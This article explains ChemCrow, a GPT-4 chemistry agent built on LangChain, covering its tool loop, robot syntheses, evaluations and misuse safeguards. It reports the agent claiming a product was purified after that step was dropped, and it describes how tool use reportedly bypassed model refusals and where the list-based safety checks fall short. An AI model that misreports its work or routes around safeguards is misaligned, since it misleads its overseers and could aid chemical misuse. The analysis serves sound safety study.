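# ChemCrow and LangChain: tool-using AI agents in chemistry and their dual-use risks

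## What is ChemCrow, and what does LangChain do in it?

ChemCrow is a program that answers questions about chemistry, plans how to make molecules and, where it has access to a suitable robot, starts making them. It connects GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to specialist chemistry software and databases. Its builders were Andres M. Bran, Oliver Schilter and Philippe Schwaller of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Sam Cox and Andrew D. White of the University of Rochester in the United States, and Carlo Baldassari of IBM Research near Zurich. They posted a first preprint on 11 April 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version on 8 May 2024. The name refers to the program's use of software tools, since crows use tools well, as Schwaller pointed out in EPFL's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*.

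A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. In 2023, language models wrote fluently on almost any subject but were unreliable on questions with exactly one right answer. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. GPT-4 could not consistently multiply 12,345 by 98,765 (the answer is 1,219,253,925). It also could not consistently convert an IUPAC name, the systematic name that chemists derive from a molecule's structure by fixed rules, into the structure. Ordinary software can do both tasks exactly, using a calculator for the multiplication and the free program OPSIN for the names.

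Chemists also had plenty of other good software, including programs that predict the product of a reaction, estimate a molecule's properties, or work backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a laboratory can buy (retrosynthesis). But each program tended to have its own closed environment, its own interface and a steep learning curve, and many experimental chemists lack the programming skills to pass the output of one program to the next. The language model could follow a request in plain English but got the chemistry wrong, so ChemCrow has it run these programs, which get the chemistry right.

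In this kind of program, called an agent, a language model chooses actions and sees their results until it has an answer. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function the agent can run. The only information the model gets about a tool is its name, description and input format. GPT-4 only writes text. An ordinary program around it reads that text, recognises any request for a tool and runs the tool, so GPT-4 never accesses a database or controls a robot directly.

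Developers can build that surrounding program with LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to prompts, data and tools. Harrison Chase launched it in October 2022, about six months before ChemCrow appeared. It provides ready-made parts for tasks common to most language model applications, such as sending text to a model, filling in prompt templates, loading and searching documents, storing conversation history, and running agents. ChemCrow mainly uses the parts for agents.

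### One request, step by step

ChemCrow's method comes from two 2022 designs, ReAct and MRKL. Yao and colleagues described ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Karpas and colleagues described MRKL, an architecture that connects a language model to outside sources of knowledge and to separate modules for exact reasoning. Bran and colleagues took a fixed cycle of Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation from these designs.

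The program first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools with a description of each and the input it expects, and instructions for formatting the reply. GPT-4 then writes a Thought, a sentence or two about the state of the task and what to do next. It writes the name of one tool after the keyword Action, and the text to pass to that tool after Action Input. Generation pauses here because the model predicts the next token and would otherwise go on to write a plausible result itself. The program runs the tool with the given input and adds the output to the text under the keyword Observation. GPT-4 receives the updated text and writes the next Thought. The cycle ends when the model writes a Final Answer instead of another Action.

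The authors published logs of their experiments, which show the cycle at work. In the best-known run, in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs* (the account belongs to White's laboratory in Rochester), the user typed a single sentence asking the agent to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. GPT-4 called five tools:

1. **WebSearch**, with a query for a common insect-repellent molecule. The Observation was one word, DEET, the active ingredient of many commercial repellents.
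2. **Name2SMILES**, with the input "DEET". This returned the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. (Ethanol, for instance, is CCO.) Most of the later tools need this form.
3. **RXNPlanner**, with the SMILES string. The tool obtained 16 candidate routes from an IBM service, selected one and returned a procedure in English.
4. **ExplosiveCheck**, on the product and its ingredients. The reply was that the molecule is not known to be explosive.
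5. **RXNExecute**, which prepared the procedure for IBM's robot, waited for the user to confirm the launch, and followed the synthesis to its end.

GPT-4 worked out the order of these steps from the tool descriptions and from each Observation as it came in. The user did not name a molecule, and the program contains no rule that a search should come before a conversion to SMILES. This flexibility also helps with mistakes. In another of the published runs, GPT-4 gave a safety tool a SMILES string when the tool required a CAS number, the registry number that identifies a chemical. The error message came back as an ordinary Observation, GPT-4 called a different tool to look up the number, and the second attempt worked.

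The repellent run also contains a small error, which arose because GPT-4 receives only the information that a tool's author includes in the tool's output. While preparing the procedure, RXNExecute deleted the purification step to make the plan valid for the robot, but the Observation returned to GPT-4 was only that the synthesis was complete. GPT-4 then wrote in its Final Answer that the product had been purified. Presumably it was repeating the planner's earlier description, which was the only detailed account of the procedure in its text.

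### Who wrote which part

Bran and colleagues discuss LangChain in one paragraph of their methods section, where they say they used it to integrate the external tools. LangChain's source code shows more clearly what that covers. It includes a module for MRKL agents, which a note at the top describes as an attempt to implement the MRKL paper. The module uses a standard Tool class, which packages any Python function with its name and description, and a helper that turns a set of tools into text for the prompt. LangChain's reference documentation lists the remaining pieces: standard blocks of prompt text, including the format instructions; a parser that converts the model's output into either an action or a finish; and the AgentExecutor, which runs the loop. LangChain also came with some finished tools, and ChemCrow uses one of them, the Python shell, without changes.

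The team wrote ChemCrow's chemistry tools or adapted them from other people's work. Name2SMILES, for example, sends a chemical's name to the catalogue of the supplier Chemspace. If that fails, it tries PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, and as a last resort it runs OPSIN. The language model only supplies the name and receives a SMILES string. Several other tools rest on software that White had already written or co-written, including a package for answering questions from scientific papers and another for generating variants of a molecule. The reaction tools build on research that Schwaller had helped lead. LangChain could not have supplied any of this, and a team without that background would have had much more to do than connect parts.

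With the tools in place, starting the agent takes little code. The published notebooks load the tools, create a ChemCrow object with "gpt-4" as the model and a temperature of 0.1 (a low setting that makes the model's word choice less random), and pass it the task. The variable that holds the agent is named "mrkl".

LangChain's standard loop seems to have been too fragile for ChemCrow. It required the model to keep to a set format, and a reply without the "Action" or "Action Input" line caused an error that stopped the run. Deepak S V reported in *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, a contribution to LangChain's code, that this failure was especially common with the cheaper model GPT-3.5-turbo, and fixed it by sending the model a message naming the missing line. ChemCrow appears to have had its own fix. Most of the logs show a RetryAgentExecutor in place of LangChain's standard AgentExecutor.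 A class with that name exists in *robust-mrkl*, a small package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which programmers install Python code. Its PyPI page describes a LangChain agent that retries and uses a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation.

The link between robust-mrkl and ChemCrow is inferred from names, but the inference is strong. The *robust-mrkl* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software, lists the package under the GitHub account "whitead". *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the October preprint of the ChemCrow paper, credits another package from that account to Andrew White. A retry also appears in the log of a question about a boiling point, which opens with the Observation "Invalid or incomplete response", after which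 GPT-4 produces a well-formed Action and the run proceeds normally. The log for one of the catalyst syntheses shows the plain AgentExecutor and different tool names, so the team may have begun with LangChain's version and replaced it later. The replacement was a small job, with an installable file under six kilobytes, because LangChain still does nearly everything.

### The tools

Bran and colleagues put the number of tools at 18 in the journal version, but they describe 19 in its methods section, and 19 tools loaded according to one of the logs. They do not explain the difference. The tool descriptions fall into four groups.

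The **general tools** are not specific to chemistry. WebSearch returns extracts from the first page of Google results. LitSearch answers questions from scientific papers, and by default the agent chooses it over WebSearch. It converts the question and passages from the papers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It then selects the passages nearest to the question. A language model summarises each passage as it relates to the question, then uses the summaries to write an answer with references. The Python shell lets GPT-4 write and run code, for calculations or for training a small machine-learning model on a table of data. The Human tool lets the agent ask the user a question when the model is unsure how to continue, or when the user has told the agent to ask before taking certain steps.

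The eight **molecule tools** are the largest group. Name2SMILES and Name2CAS convert a molecule's name into a SMILES string or a CAS number. SMILES2Weight gives the molecular weight, and SMILES2Price finds the cheapest offer on the market. FuncGroups lists a molecule's functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how it reacts. ModifyMol applies reactions from a stock of 50 that medicinal chemists consider robust, and returns one close variant of the starting molecule. PatentCheck reports whether a molecule appears in a patent. It works offline using a Bloom filter, a very compact record of a set that can sometimes wrongly report that a molecule is in the set but never misses one that is.

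Similarity compares two molecules. It first describes each by a fingerprint, a record of the small structural fragments around its atoms. If one molecule has *a* fragments, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the tool returns the Tanimoto similarity:

T = c / (a + b − c)

The score is 0 for molecules with no fragments in common and 1 for molecules with identical fingerprints. Two molecules with ten fragments each, six of them shared, would score 6/14, or about 0.43. A drug chemist might use the score to find compounds similar to a known one, and ChemCrow's safety check also uses it. The score measures only structure, so molecules with a high score can still behave quite differently in the body.

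ChemCrow has three **safety tools**. The controlled-chemical check compares a requested molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and ExplosiveCheck looks up whether a substance is officially classified as explosive. SafetySummary collects the PubChem data on a substance and has a language model summarise them under four headings: risks to the person handling it, general hazard classifications, effects on the environment, and societal impact (here, whether the substance is a known controlled chemical). Where PubChem has no data, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own training, provided it labels the information as such.

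The **reaction tools** are NameRXN, ReactionPredict, ReactionPlanner and ReactionExecute. The last two appear in the logs as RXNPlanner and RXNExecute. NameRXN recognises which of several hundred named reactions a transformation belongs to, and it runs on commercial software from NextMove. The other three depend on IBM.

### IBM's planner and robot

IBM Research offers its reaction software as an online service, RXN for Chemistry, which other programs can call. The service is built around the Molecular Transformer, a neural network that treats a chemical reaction as a translation problem. Schwaller was the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced it. The network takes the SMILES text of the starting materials and outputs the SMILES text of the product. ReactionPredict uses it in this direction.

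ReactionPlanner works backwards from the target molecule. It adds a search procedure for multi-step routes and another model that converts the chosen route into machine-readable instructions with solvents and conditions. The ChemCrow team added a stage in which a language model rewrites these instructions in English. IBM's software therefore produces the synthesis route, while GPT-4 decides that the task needs a plan and for which molecule, and explains the result. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with access to the same tools could use them one by one, "with likely the same result". The agent saves the user from running each tool separately.

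ReactionExecute connects the agent to RoboRXN, IBM's proprietary robotic laboratory, which accepts instructions over the internet. The predicted procedures often failed the platform's validation at first, typically because a step had too little solvent or called for an invalid purification. ReactionExecute therefore fetches the platform's error messages, has a language model correct the instructions, and resubmits them until no errors remain. It then asks the user for permission to launch. The logs show this as a yes-or-no question, and somebody typed "yes" in both robot runs. The robot then made the repellent and three catalysts.

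The correcting loop needed no human help in the repellent run, apart from permission to launch, but the log for one of the catalysts shows a minor intervention. The robot failed to recognise an ingredient, the program stopped and requested help, and a person typed in a general rule for rewriting the names of such ingredients. The model applied the rule to that ingredient and then, without further prompting, to a second one. This qualifies the journal version's claim that the loop removes the need for human intervention, as well as the word "autonomous" in the paper's abstract.

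### The versions and the public code

The ChemCrow paper changed a good deal in its first thirteen months. The number of tools rose from 13 in the first preprint of April 2023 to 17 in a June revision and 18 in the October version, and stayed at 18 in the journal version of May 2024. Statements about "the ChemCrow paper" can therefore refer to rather different texts, and the versions differ most on misuse.

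Readers cannot download the full system described in the paper, but by October 2023 the authors had released an open-source version with the main agent and at most a dozen of the tools. Anyone can install it from PyPI and, with a paid key for OpenAI's models, ask it a question in three lines of Python, such as the instructions' example about the molecular weight of Tylenol. According to the notice on *ChemCrow*'s PyPI page, the package lacks some of the paper's tools because of restrictions on the use of outside services, and it will not give the same results as the paper. The notice for an earlier release also gave concern about dual use as a reason for the missing tools.

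## How well did ChemCrow work, and how much did the tools help?

Bran and colleagues used the full ChemCrow system, not the public package, to make molecules in a laboratory. They also compared its written answers with those of GPT-4 alone. The comparison is better evidence than the laboratory work of how much the tools helped, because GPT-4 answered without them.

### Five molecules

RoboRXN made four compounds from ChemCrow's plans, all already known to chemists: DEET and the Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto catalysts. In one request, ChemCrow had to choose the catalyst itself. The task was to find one in the thiourea family that speeds up the Diels-Alder reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules into a ring, and then synthesize it.

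According to the supplement to the journal version, each of the robot's four syntheses was a single reaction between two ingredients. The three catalysts shared one ingredient, so making them was close to repeating one experiment with a different second ingredient each time. Bran and colleagues checked a small sample of each product in a mass spectrometer, and the masses matched (for DEET, 192.14 against an expected 192). The robot evidently made the right compounds, but the supplement gives no yields, so how much of each it made, and how pure they were, is unknown.

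The authors concede that a person using the same tools separately would likely have got the same syntheses, so the four products are weak evidence that GPT-4 knew much chemistry.

The fifth molecule was a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. The user gave ChemCrow a dataset of 20,247 combinations of chromophores and solvents, with measured properties, and asked it to train a model to predict the wavelength a molecule absorbs most strongly. ChemCrow cleaned the data and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model's typical error was 37 nanometres (nm), measured as root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight. ChemCrow then used the model to suggest a molecule with a target absorption wavelength of 369 nm.

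The suggestion came from a pool of 35 candidates. Applying 50 standard reactions to ingredients in the robot's stock had produced a larger set. Filters then removed every molecule for which IBM's planner found no route from the stock and every molecule found in patents or PubChem, so any choice from the pool would have counted as new. Chemists appear to have made the chosen molecule by hand, since the procedure calls for ordinary flasks and a purification column instead of the robot's steel reactors.

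The molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nm, 33 nm short of the target. The model's typical error was 37 nm, so it did roughly as well on this unfamiliar molecule as in its own test. That is respectable, because the most similar molecule in the training data had a Tanimoto score of only 0.385. But the team made just one of the 35 candidates, and without measurements on some of the others, nobody can tell whether the model chose better than a random draw. Bran and colleagues write that the molecule has "approximately the desired property", which is fair if "approximately" means within the model's error.

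### Two rounds of grading

For the first preprint, Bran and colleagues gave the same tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4, which had no tools but was told to act as an expert chemist. They scored the written answers themselves, from 1 to 10 for accuracy and again for completing the task. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 for accuracy against 4.79 for GPT-4, and 9.62 for completion against 6.87. GPT-4 lost accuracy marks mostly for giving the wrong name or structure for a molecule, or for predicting the wrong reaction.

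People who build a system are poor judges of it. ChemCrow's developers acknowledged this problem and wrote that an impartial team of chemists should compare the answers in an A/B experiment, in which graders judge two alternatives side by side. A 2024 review still quotes the original scores, so readers can easily come across them without learning who graded the answers.

The journal version comes much closer to the test the authors had asked for. Four expert chemists graded the answers to 14 tasks on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully the task was completed. The supplement gives no scores for one of the 14, because ChemCrow stopped at a safety check. The team randomised the order of the two answers for each task. It also ran ChemCrow's output through an extra summarising step, which removed the telltale Thought and Action lines and made it look like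 an ordinary chatbot's reply.

The masking was probably incomplete, because ChemCrow's synthesis answers kept the quantities, temperatures and reaction times from IBM's planner, and an experienced chemist might recognise the style. A separate problem was that some chemical names in GPT-4's answers did not match the reactions described, so whoever prepared the grading sheet had to guess which molecule to draw.

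The four chemists preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone overall, on accuracy and on completeness, especially for harder tasks. They rated the two systems' reasoning about equal, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both, although the paper's conclusion lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages. On easy, well-known targets such as paracetamol, the chemists preferred GPT-4 alone, which could give a fuller answer from memory. These targets included DEET, the molecule in ChemCrow's best-known demonstration.

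ChemCrow was at some disadvantage on such tasks because the team had instructed it to prefer tools to its own knowledge in every experiment. But the choice of tasks favored ChemCrow. The team and the chemists who helped them designed the set partly to test the use of chemistry tools, so many of the tasks required something that ChemCrow had and GPT-4 lacked. The team lists this bias among the study's limits. They also did not test an intermediate case, such as GPT-4 with only a web search, which would have helped to separate the value of the chemistry software from the value of looking things up.

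### GPT-4 as a grader

The team also had GPT-4 grade the answers as if it were a teacher with two students. The journal version calls this grader EvaluatorGPT. It rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equal in the first preprint, and rated plain GPT-4 higher in the journal version. Both results contradicted the human graders' ratings.

Some of the disagreement in the preprint came from the grader's prompt, which said to consider only the clarity and quality of the thought process and whether the answer addressed the whole problem. It left out factual accuracy, where the human scores differed most. The journal version describes a prompt that asked whether the overall thought process was correct, and the grader still got it wrong.

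The supplement gives a good example in the synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed joining two ingredients in one step and gave the solvent, temperature and time. The robot had made the catalyst by this reaction. GPT-4 proposed a long route that added unnecessary protecting groups (temporary caps on reactive parts of a molecule), gave names that chemical software could not read, and never arrived at the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT still gave GPT-4 the higher grade, with praise for its handling of protecting groups and its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

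Bran and colleagues' explanation is that a model which cannot solve a problem also lacks the knowledge to mark solutions to it. EvaluatorGPT could not detect that the long route failed, so it could judge only features such as fluency, organisation and apparent completeness. GPT-4's answer looked stronger on all of these. Its unnecessary steps even helped, because each one added technical vocabulary.

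The same grader did better when the fault was visible in the text. One task in the first preprint asked for a synthesis of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the price of the ingredients. ChemCrow gave prices and GPT-4 did not, and the grader scored them 9 and 6. A missing price is easier to detect than a reaction that does not work, because such a reaction looks much like a working one when written down.

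### Right tools, wrong conclusions

Human graders saw one answer from each system per task, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The supplement therefore includes a small repeat test. The team ran ChemCrow five times on a question about adding hydrogen to a molecule with a triple bond between two carbon atoms. One catalyst stops the reaction at a double bond, while another takes it to a single bond. ChemCrow had to predict both products and explain the difference.

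The tools returned the correct products in all five runs, but in two of them GPT-4 misread one of the products. It described CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1 as an alkene, a molecule with a carbon-carbon double bond outside the ring. SMILES marks such a bond with an equals sign, and this string has none, so the two carbons at the start are joined by a single bond. GPT-4 then gave a wrong account of how the two reactions differ. Five runs on one question are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 misreads correct tool output.

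A similar error appears in the first preprint. When the user asked whether it would be cheaper to make atorvastatin or buy it, ChemCrow looked up the ingredients and correctly added their prices to get $91. It then compared this with the $6 price of one milligram of the finished drug and recommended buying. The comparison was meaningless because the $91 covered packs of various sizes, including half a litre of solvent. Every price came from the price tool. The preprint attributes the error to a lack of understanding of stoichiometry, the arithmetic of how much of each ingredient a reaction uses.

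### A larger test of the tools

Fourteen tasks are too few to show how much tools help in chemistry generally. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) at Ohio State University ran a much larger test in *ChemToolAgent*, first posted as *Tooling or Not Tooling?*. They built an agent, ChemToolAgent, on the same ReAct loop as ChemCrow, with 29 tools, including 16 new ones and six improved versions of ChemCrow's. They tested both agents on 1,086 questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared them with the same models without tools.

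Of the questions, 700 were specialised tasks, 50 for each of 14 types, such as converting a structure into a name or predicting the product of a reaction. The other 386 were exam questions, from high school to graduate level. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o, as percentages correct.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Systematic name from SMILES | 0 | 2 | 70 |
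| Side effects of a drug | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 72 | 78 |
| Ingredients for a target molecule | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| High school and college questions (MMLU) | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Graduate questions (GPQA) | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

Suitable tools greatly improved results on the specialised tasks. ChemCrow raised GPT-4o's score for predicting reaction products from 12% to 72%, which supports the original paper on the kind of work it emphasised most. ChemCrow did worse than the model alone where it had no suitable tool, as with side effects. The retest may understate how well the original system worked, because the public version has at most a dozen tools, while Yu and colleagues describe ChemCrow as having 18.

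Tools mostly lowered scores on the exam questions. ChemCrow scored below the bare model on all three sets, with either language model. ChemToolAgent did so in five of six comparisons, the exception being the college calculations with Claude, where it scored 65.9% against 60.7%. Some of the gaps are small, and the graduate set has only 93 questions, but the direction is consistent. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 43.3% with ChemCrow, while Claude's fell only from 76.7% to 68.6%, so the result must also depend on how well a given model works with the agent's format.

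To find out why, a chemist examined the questions that ChemToolAgent got wrong with GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the errors came from the tools, mainly from wrong predictions by neural networks. The agent almost always chose the right tool and used it properly. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of the errors were in reasoning, typically small slips in an otherwise sound approach, such as misapplying a fact or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis.

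Yu and colleagues suggest that running an agent distracts the model, which has to understand the task, choose tools and interpret their output while keeping track of the question. They also suggest that tool output can conflict with what the model learned in training. They did not test either explanation directly, but their results fit the human grading of ChemCrow, in which GPT-4 without tools did best on familiar molecules. Tools help with operations that the model performs badly, but they can make answers worse when the model can already answer correctly without them.

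### AI chemistry in 2026

The models in these tests are now several generations old. One response to their weakness in chemistry was to train the knowledge into the model itself. FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory listed among the affiliations on ChemCrow's journal version, described its attempt in *ether0*. The team took a general model that the French company Mistral released in early 2025 and improved its work with molecules through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

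The most substantial laboratory results of 2026 came from combining a general model with specialist systems, as ChemCrow did, but with the general model playing a larger part in the chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) reports work with Molecule.one, based in Warsaw and San Francisco. The two companies connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, which runs an automated laboratory. The open-ended goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction.

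The system generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and human chemists chose four of the highest-ranked. The most promising concerned Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon-nitrogen bonds but gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules common in medicines. GPT-5.4 suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant. Maria turned the proposal into laboratory instructions and ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, the second based on the results of the first.

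The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight of them. A mean yield of 25% is still low, but this result is far stronger evidence than ChemCrow's four syntheses because it measures improvement against a baseline across many molecules. Of the other three proposals, two also worked in Maria's laboratory and one failed.

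People still wrote the prompts, selected the proposals, prepared materials and corrected details of the plans, for instance by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. This is why OpenAI calls the work near-autonomous. The whole project took three months. Unlike in ChemCrow's syntheses, the central chemical idea came from the language model.

Molecule.one's work with Google DeepMind went faster. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Google's Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated a new process in 31 days. The process joins two common kinds of ingredient, amines and aldehydes, at a nitrogen atom, then removes the nitrogen to leave them linked by a carbon-carbon bond, all in one pot. A Russian-language news report based on the company's account, *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия* ("Artificial intelligence accelerates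 scientific discoveries"), dates the start to 2 October 2026. The system had the idea within three days and later took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists checked and corrected. The first trials fell short of expectations. The trade site Chemeurope reports in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* that most of the resulting molecular frameworks have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

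Specialist chemistry software is still used alongside these stronger models. In October 2026, Molecule.one reported that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the company has an obvious interest in that comparison. Google DeepMind has been adding chemistry "skills" to Antigravity, its agent platform. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skills for searching compounds and proposing new ones in drug discovery. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that pair Gemini with established mass spectrometry tools to identify the molecules in a sample.

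## What did the authors say about misuse, and what do the safeguards do?

Much chemistry software is dual use, meaning that a program that helps people design medicines or plan reactions could also help someone cause harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, demonstrated this a year before ChemCrow appeared. After conference organisers asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such AI, its researchers took a program that normally steers away from toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. The program produced 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, presented the experiment as a warning to their own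 field.

The 40,000 molecules existed only as designs, and their toxicity was a prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* accepted that such models could help a weapons designer, but pointed out that finding the few designs that would work remains very difficult. Somebody would also have to make the molecule. Urbina's program did not help with that, but ChemCrow plans syntheses and looks up ingredient prices.

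In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins, the paper's fourth author, told critics that the team had not taken the decision to publish lightly, and that the article went through several rounds of comments from reviewers and editors over many months. The article's remedies were mostly about people. Hendrix, in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, lists ethical training for science and computing students and a code of conduct under which companies would train staff, secure their technology and prevent misuse. The ChemCrow team put most of its effort into checks inside the program.

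### From "significant risk" to "not currently essential"

In the abstract of the first preprint, Bran and colleagues warned of "a significant risk of misuse". In a passage on dual use, they called a model's own safeguards "fragile" once it has tools, and gave the example of a tool-using agent helping with a dangerous substance. At that stage they only proposed safety checks.

Developers such as OpenAI train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. That training may not carry over to an agent, in which the model mostly passes short inputs to other programs that supply the chemistry. Andrew White saw this himself after joining OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, a group that looked for ways the system could do harm. He joined in August 2022, months before the model's release, and described the work in *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*,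 a late 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

GPT-4's answers alarmed White at first, because its instructions for making dangerous substances looked convincing. Then he drew the structures, followed the atoms from step to step, and found that the chemistry was made up. By early November he thought there was "nothing to this". He changed his mind again around the end of the year, after connecting the model to tools. The safeguards OpenAI was building, he recalled, had "no influence whatsoever once you started doing tool calling". These experiments led to ChemCrow. White was speaking from memory about an unfinished model, but based on his account, "fragile" probably described something he had observed.

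According to the notes for *Automating Science*, Latent Space's January 2026 interview with White, the preprint led to a White House briefing at which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, presented it to the president. Government agencies also asked White whether such systems would help a country develop nuclear weapons faster.

The authors' wording became milder over the same thirteen months. In the June 2023 revision, they reported new safety measures meant to resist prompt engineering, which here means wording a request to get the model past its instructions. The October version omitted the dual-use passage and the warning in the abstract. It still had a section on risk, titled "Unintended Risks", which covered laboratory accidents, faulty reasoning and intellectual property disputes.

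The October text still contained some discussion of misuse. Bran and colleagues described a tool named ChemicalWeaponCheck and gave "current safety concerns" as the reason for not releasing the complete code. In the journal version, the tool has a new name and several other details are different.

| | October 2023 preprint | Journal version, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the list check | ChemicalWeaponCheck | ControlledChemicalCheck |
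| Stated purpose | To reduce the risk of misuse | To reduce unintended risks |
| Accepted input | CAS number | CAS number or SMILES string |
| Requests that trigger it | Modifying a molecule; planning or running a synthesis | Planning or running a synthesis |
| Response to a near match | None described | Warning above a similarity of 0.35 |
| "Societal impact" in SafetySummary | Any record of use as a weapon or for other nefarious purposes | Whether the substance is a known controlled chemical |
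| Further safeguards | Safety checks and expert review could help | Extensive measures "not currently essential" |

Although the language became milder, the check became stronger in two ways. It now accepts a structure as well as a registry number, and it responds to near matches. It also became narrower in one way, because a request to modify a molecule no longer appears among its automatic triggers.

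In the journal version, Bran and colleagues argue that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using the individual open-source tools. They conclude that extensive mitigation is not essential for now, but that developers should consider it if new tools bring notable new risks. The section still ends, as it did in October, by recommending access controls, safety guidelines and ethical policies. They do not appear to have explained publicly why they removed the dual-use passage or changed their assessment.

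The authors made a similar change to the notices on the public ChemCrow package. They gave "dual-use concern" as one reason for leaving tools out of version 0.3.4, but had dropped that reason by version 0.3.24. They did not explain this change either.

### What the checks do

ChemCrow runs a set of safety steps each time it receives a prompt, according to the workflow in Bran and colleagues' supplement. Some steps are hard-coded, so the surrounding program runs them regardless of what GPT-4 writes. Others are instructions in the prompt, which work only if GPT-4 follows them. The hard-coded steps matter more against misuse because a user in an ordinary conversation can influence what the model writes but not what the program does.

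The **controlled-chemical check** looks for the requested molecule in the three schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. The schedules range from chemicals with almost no use outside weapons to chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. The check also uses a list of weapons precursors from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. If the molecule is on any of these lists, the run stops. In the paper's example, the user gets a message that proposing compounds with similar properties would be illegal and unethical. A request for paracetamol passes, and the answer includes ordinary laboratory safety advice.

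Stopping the agent can also block legitimate work, because some listed precursors have large civilian uses. The authors evidently preferred this to letting a dangerous request through.

If the molecule is not on a list, the program calculates its Tanimoto similarity to each listed molecule and takes the highest score. Suppose that one molecule has 40 features and the other 35, and that they share 20. Together they have 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 distinct features, and the score is the shared fraction of these:

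T = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

This is just above the threshold of 0.35, so the user would see a warning. The run would not stop on that account.

A similarity threshold of 0.35 is low. The new chromophore scored between 0.373 and 0.385 with its three nearest matches in the training data, though none closely resembled it. Bran and colleagues do not state which fingerprint they used for those scores, so the comparison with the safety check is only approximate. If such loosely related pairs exceed the threshold, the check probably warns about many harmless molecules too. A cautious designer might accept that, but people tend to ignore frequent warnings. Bran and colleagues do not report how often the warning is justified.

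A list-based check detects only molecules already on the list, and structural similarity is an imperfect guide to how dangerous an unlisted molecule is.

**ExplosiveCheck** looks up a substance in PubChem and reports whether it is classified as "Explosive" under the Globally Harmonized System, the United Nations scheme for labelling hazardous chemicals. It runs automatically when a user asks for a synthesis, and can give a warning or an error. In the insect-repellent run, it returned "not known to be explosive". This means only that the tool found no such classification, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that the substance is stable.

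**SafetySummary** has a similar weakness because it relies on GPT-4 wherever PubChem has no data. Such gaps are most likely for new or obscure molecules, which GPT-4 is also least likely to know about. The summary could still be useful in prompting a chemist to look further.

These last two tools mainly prevent accidents. So does the request for permission before the robot starts, because the person who gives permission is the same person who asked for the synthesis. The program relies mainly on the controlled-chemical check to prevent deliberate misuse. That check stopped one of the 14 evaluation tasks, but one case is too few to show how reliable it is, and the check is only dependable if people run the program as it was built. The authors also note that human operators and expert chemists review and control the work on automated chemical platforms, but this oversight is missing when someone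 carries out a plan elsewhere.

### Does combining the tools add risk?

The argument in the journal version is somewhat persuasive, since most of ChemCrow's chemistry comes from programs that people can use separately. In the supplement, Bran and colleagues add that nobody should expect ChemCrow to outperform the planning software it depends on. On this view, an agent mainly adds convenience.

But convenience is also the main benefit the authors claim. They say that existing tools are difficult to combine, present ChemCrow as a solution, and write that it "lowers barriers for non-experts". If those barriers are high enough that removing them is a scientific contribution, removing them could also help a malicious non-expert. The comparison with "open-source tools" is also incomplete, since IBM's robot and NextMove's reaction classifier are proprietary.

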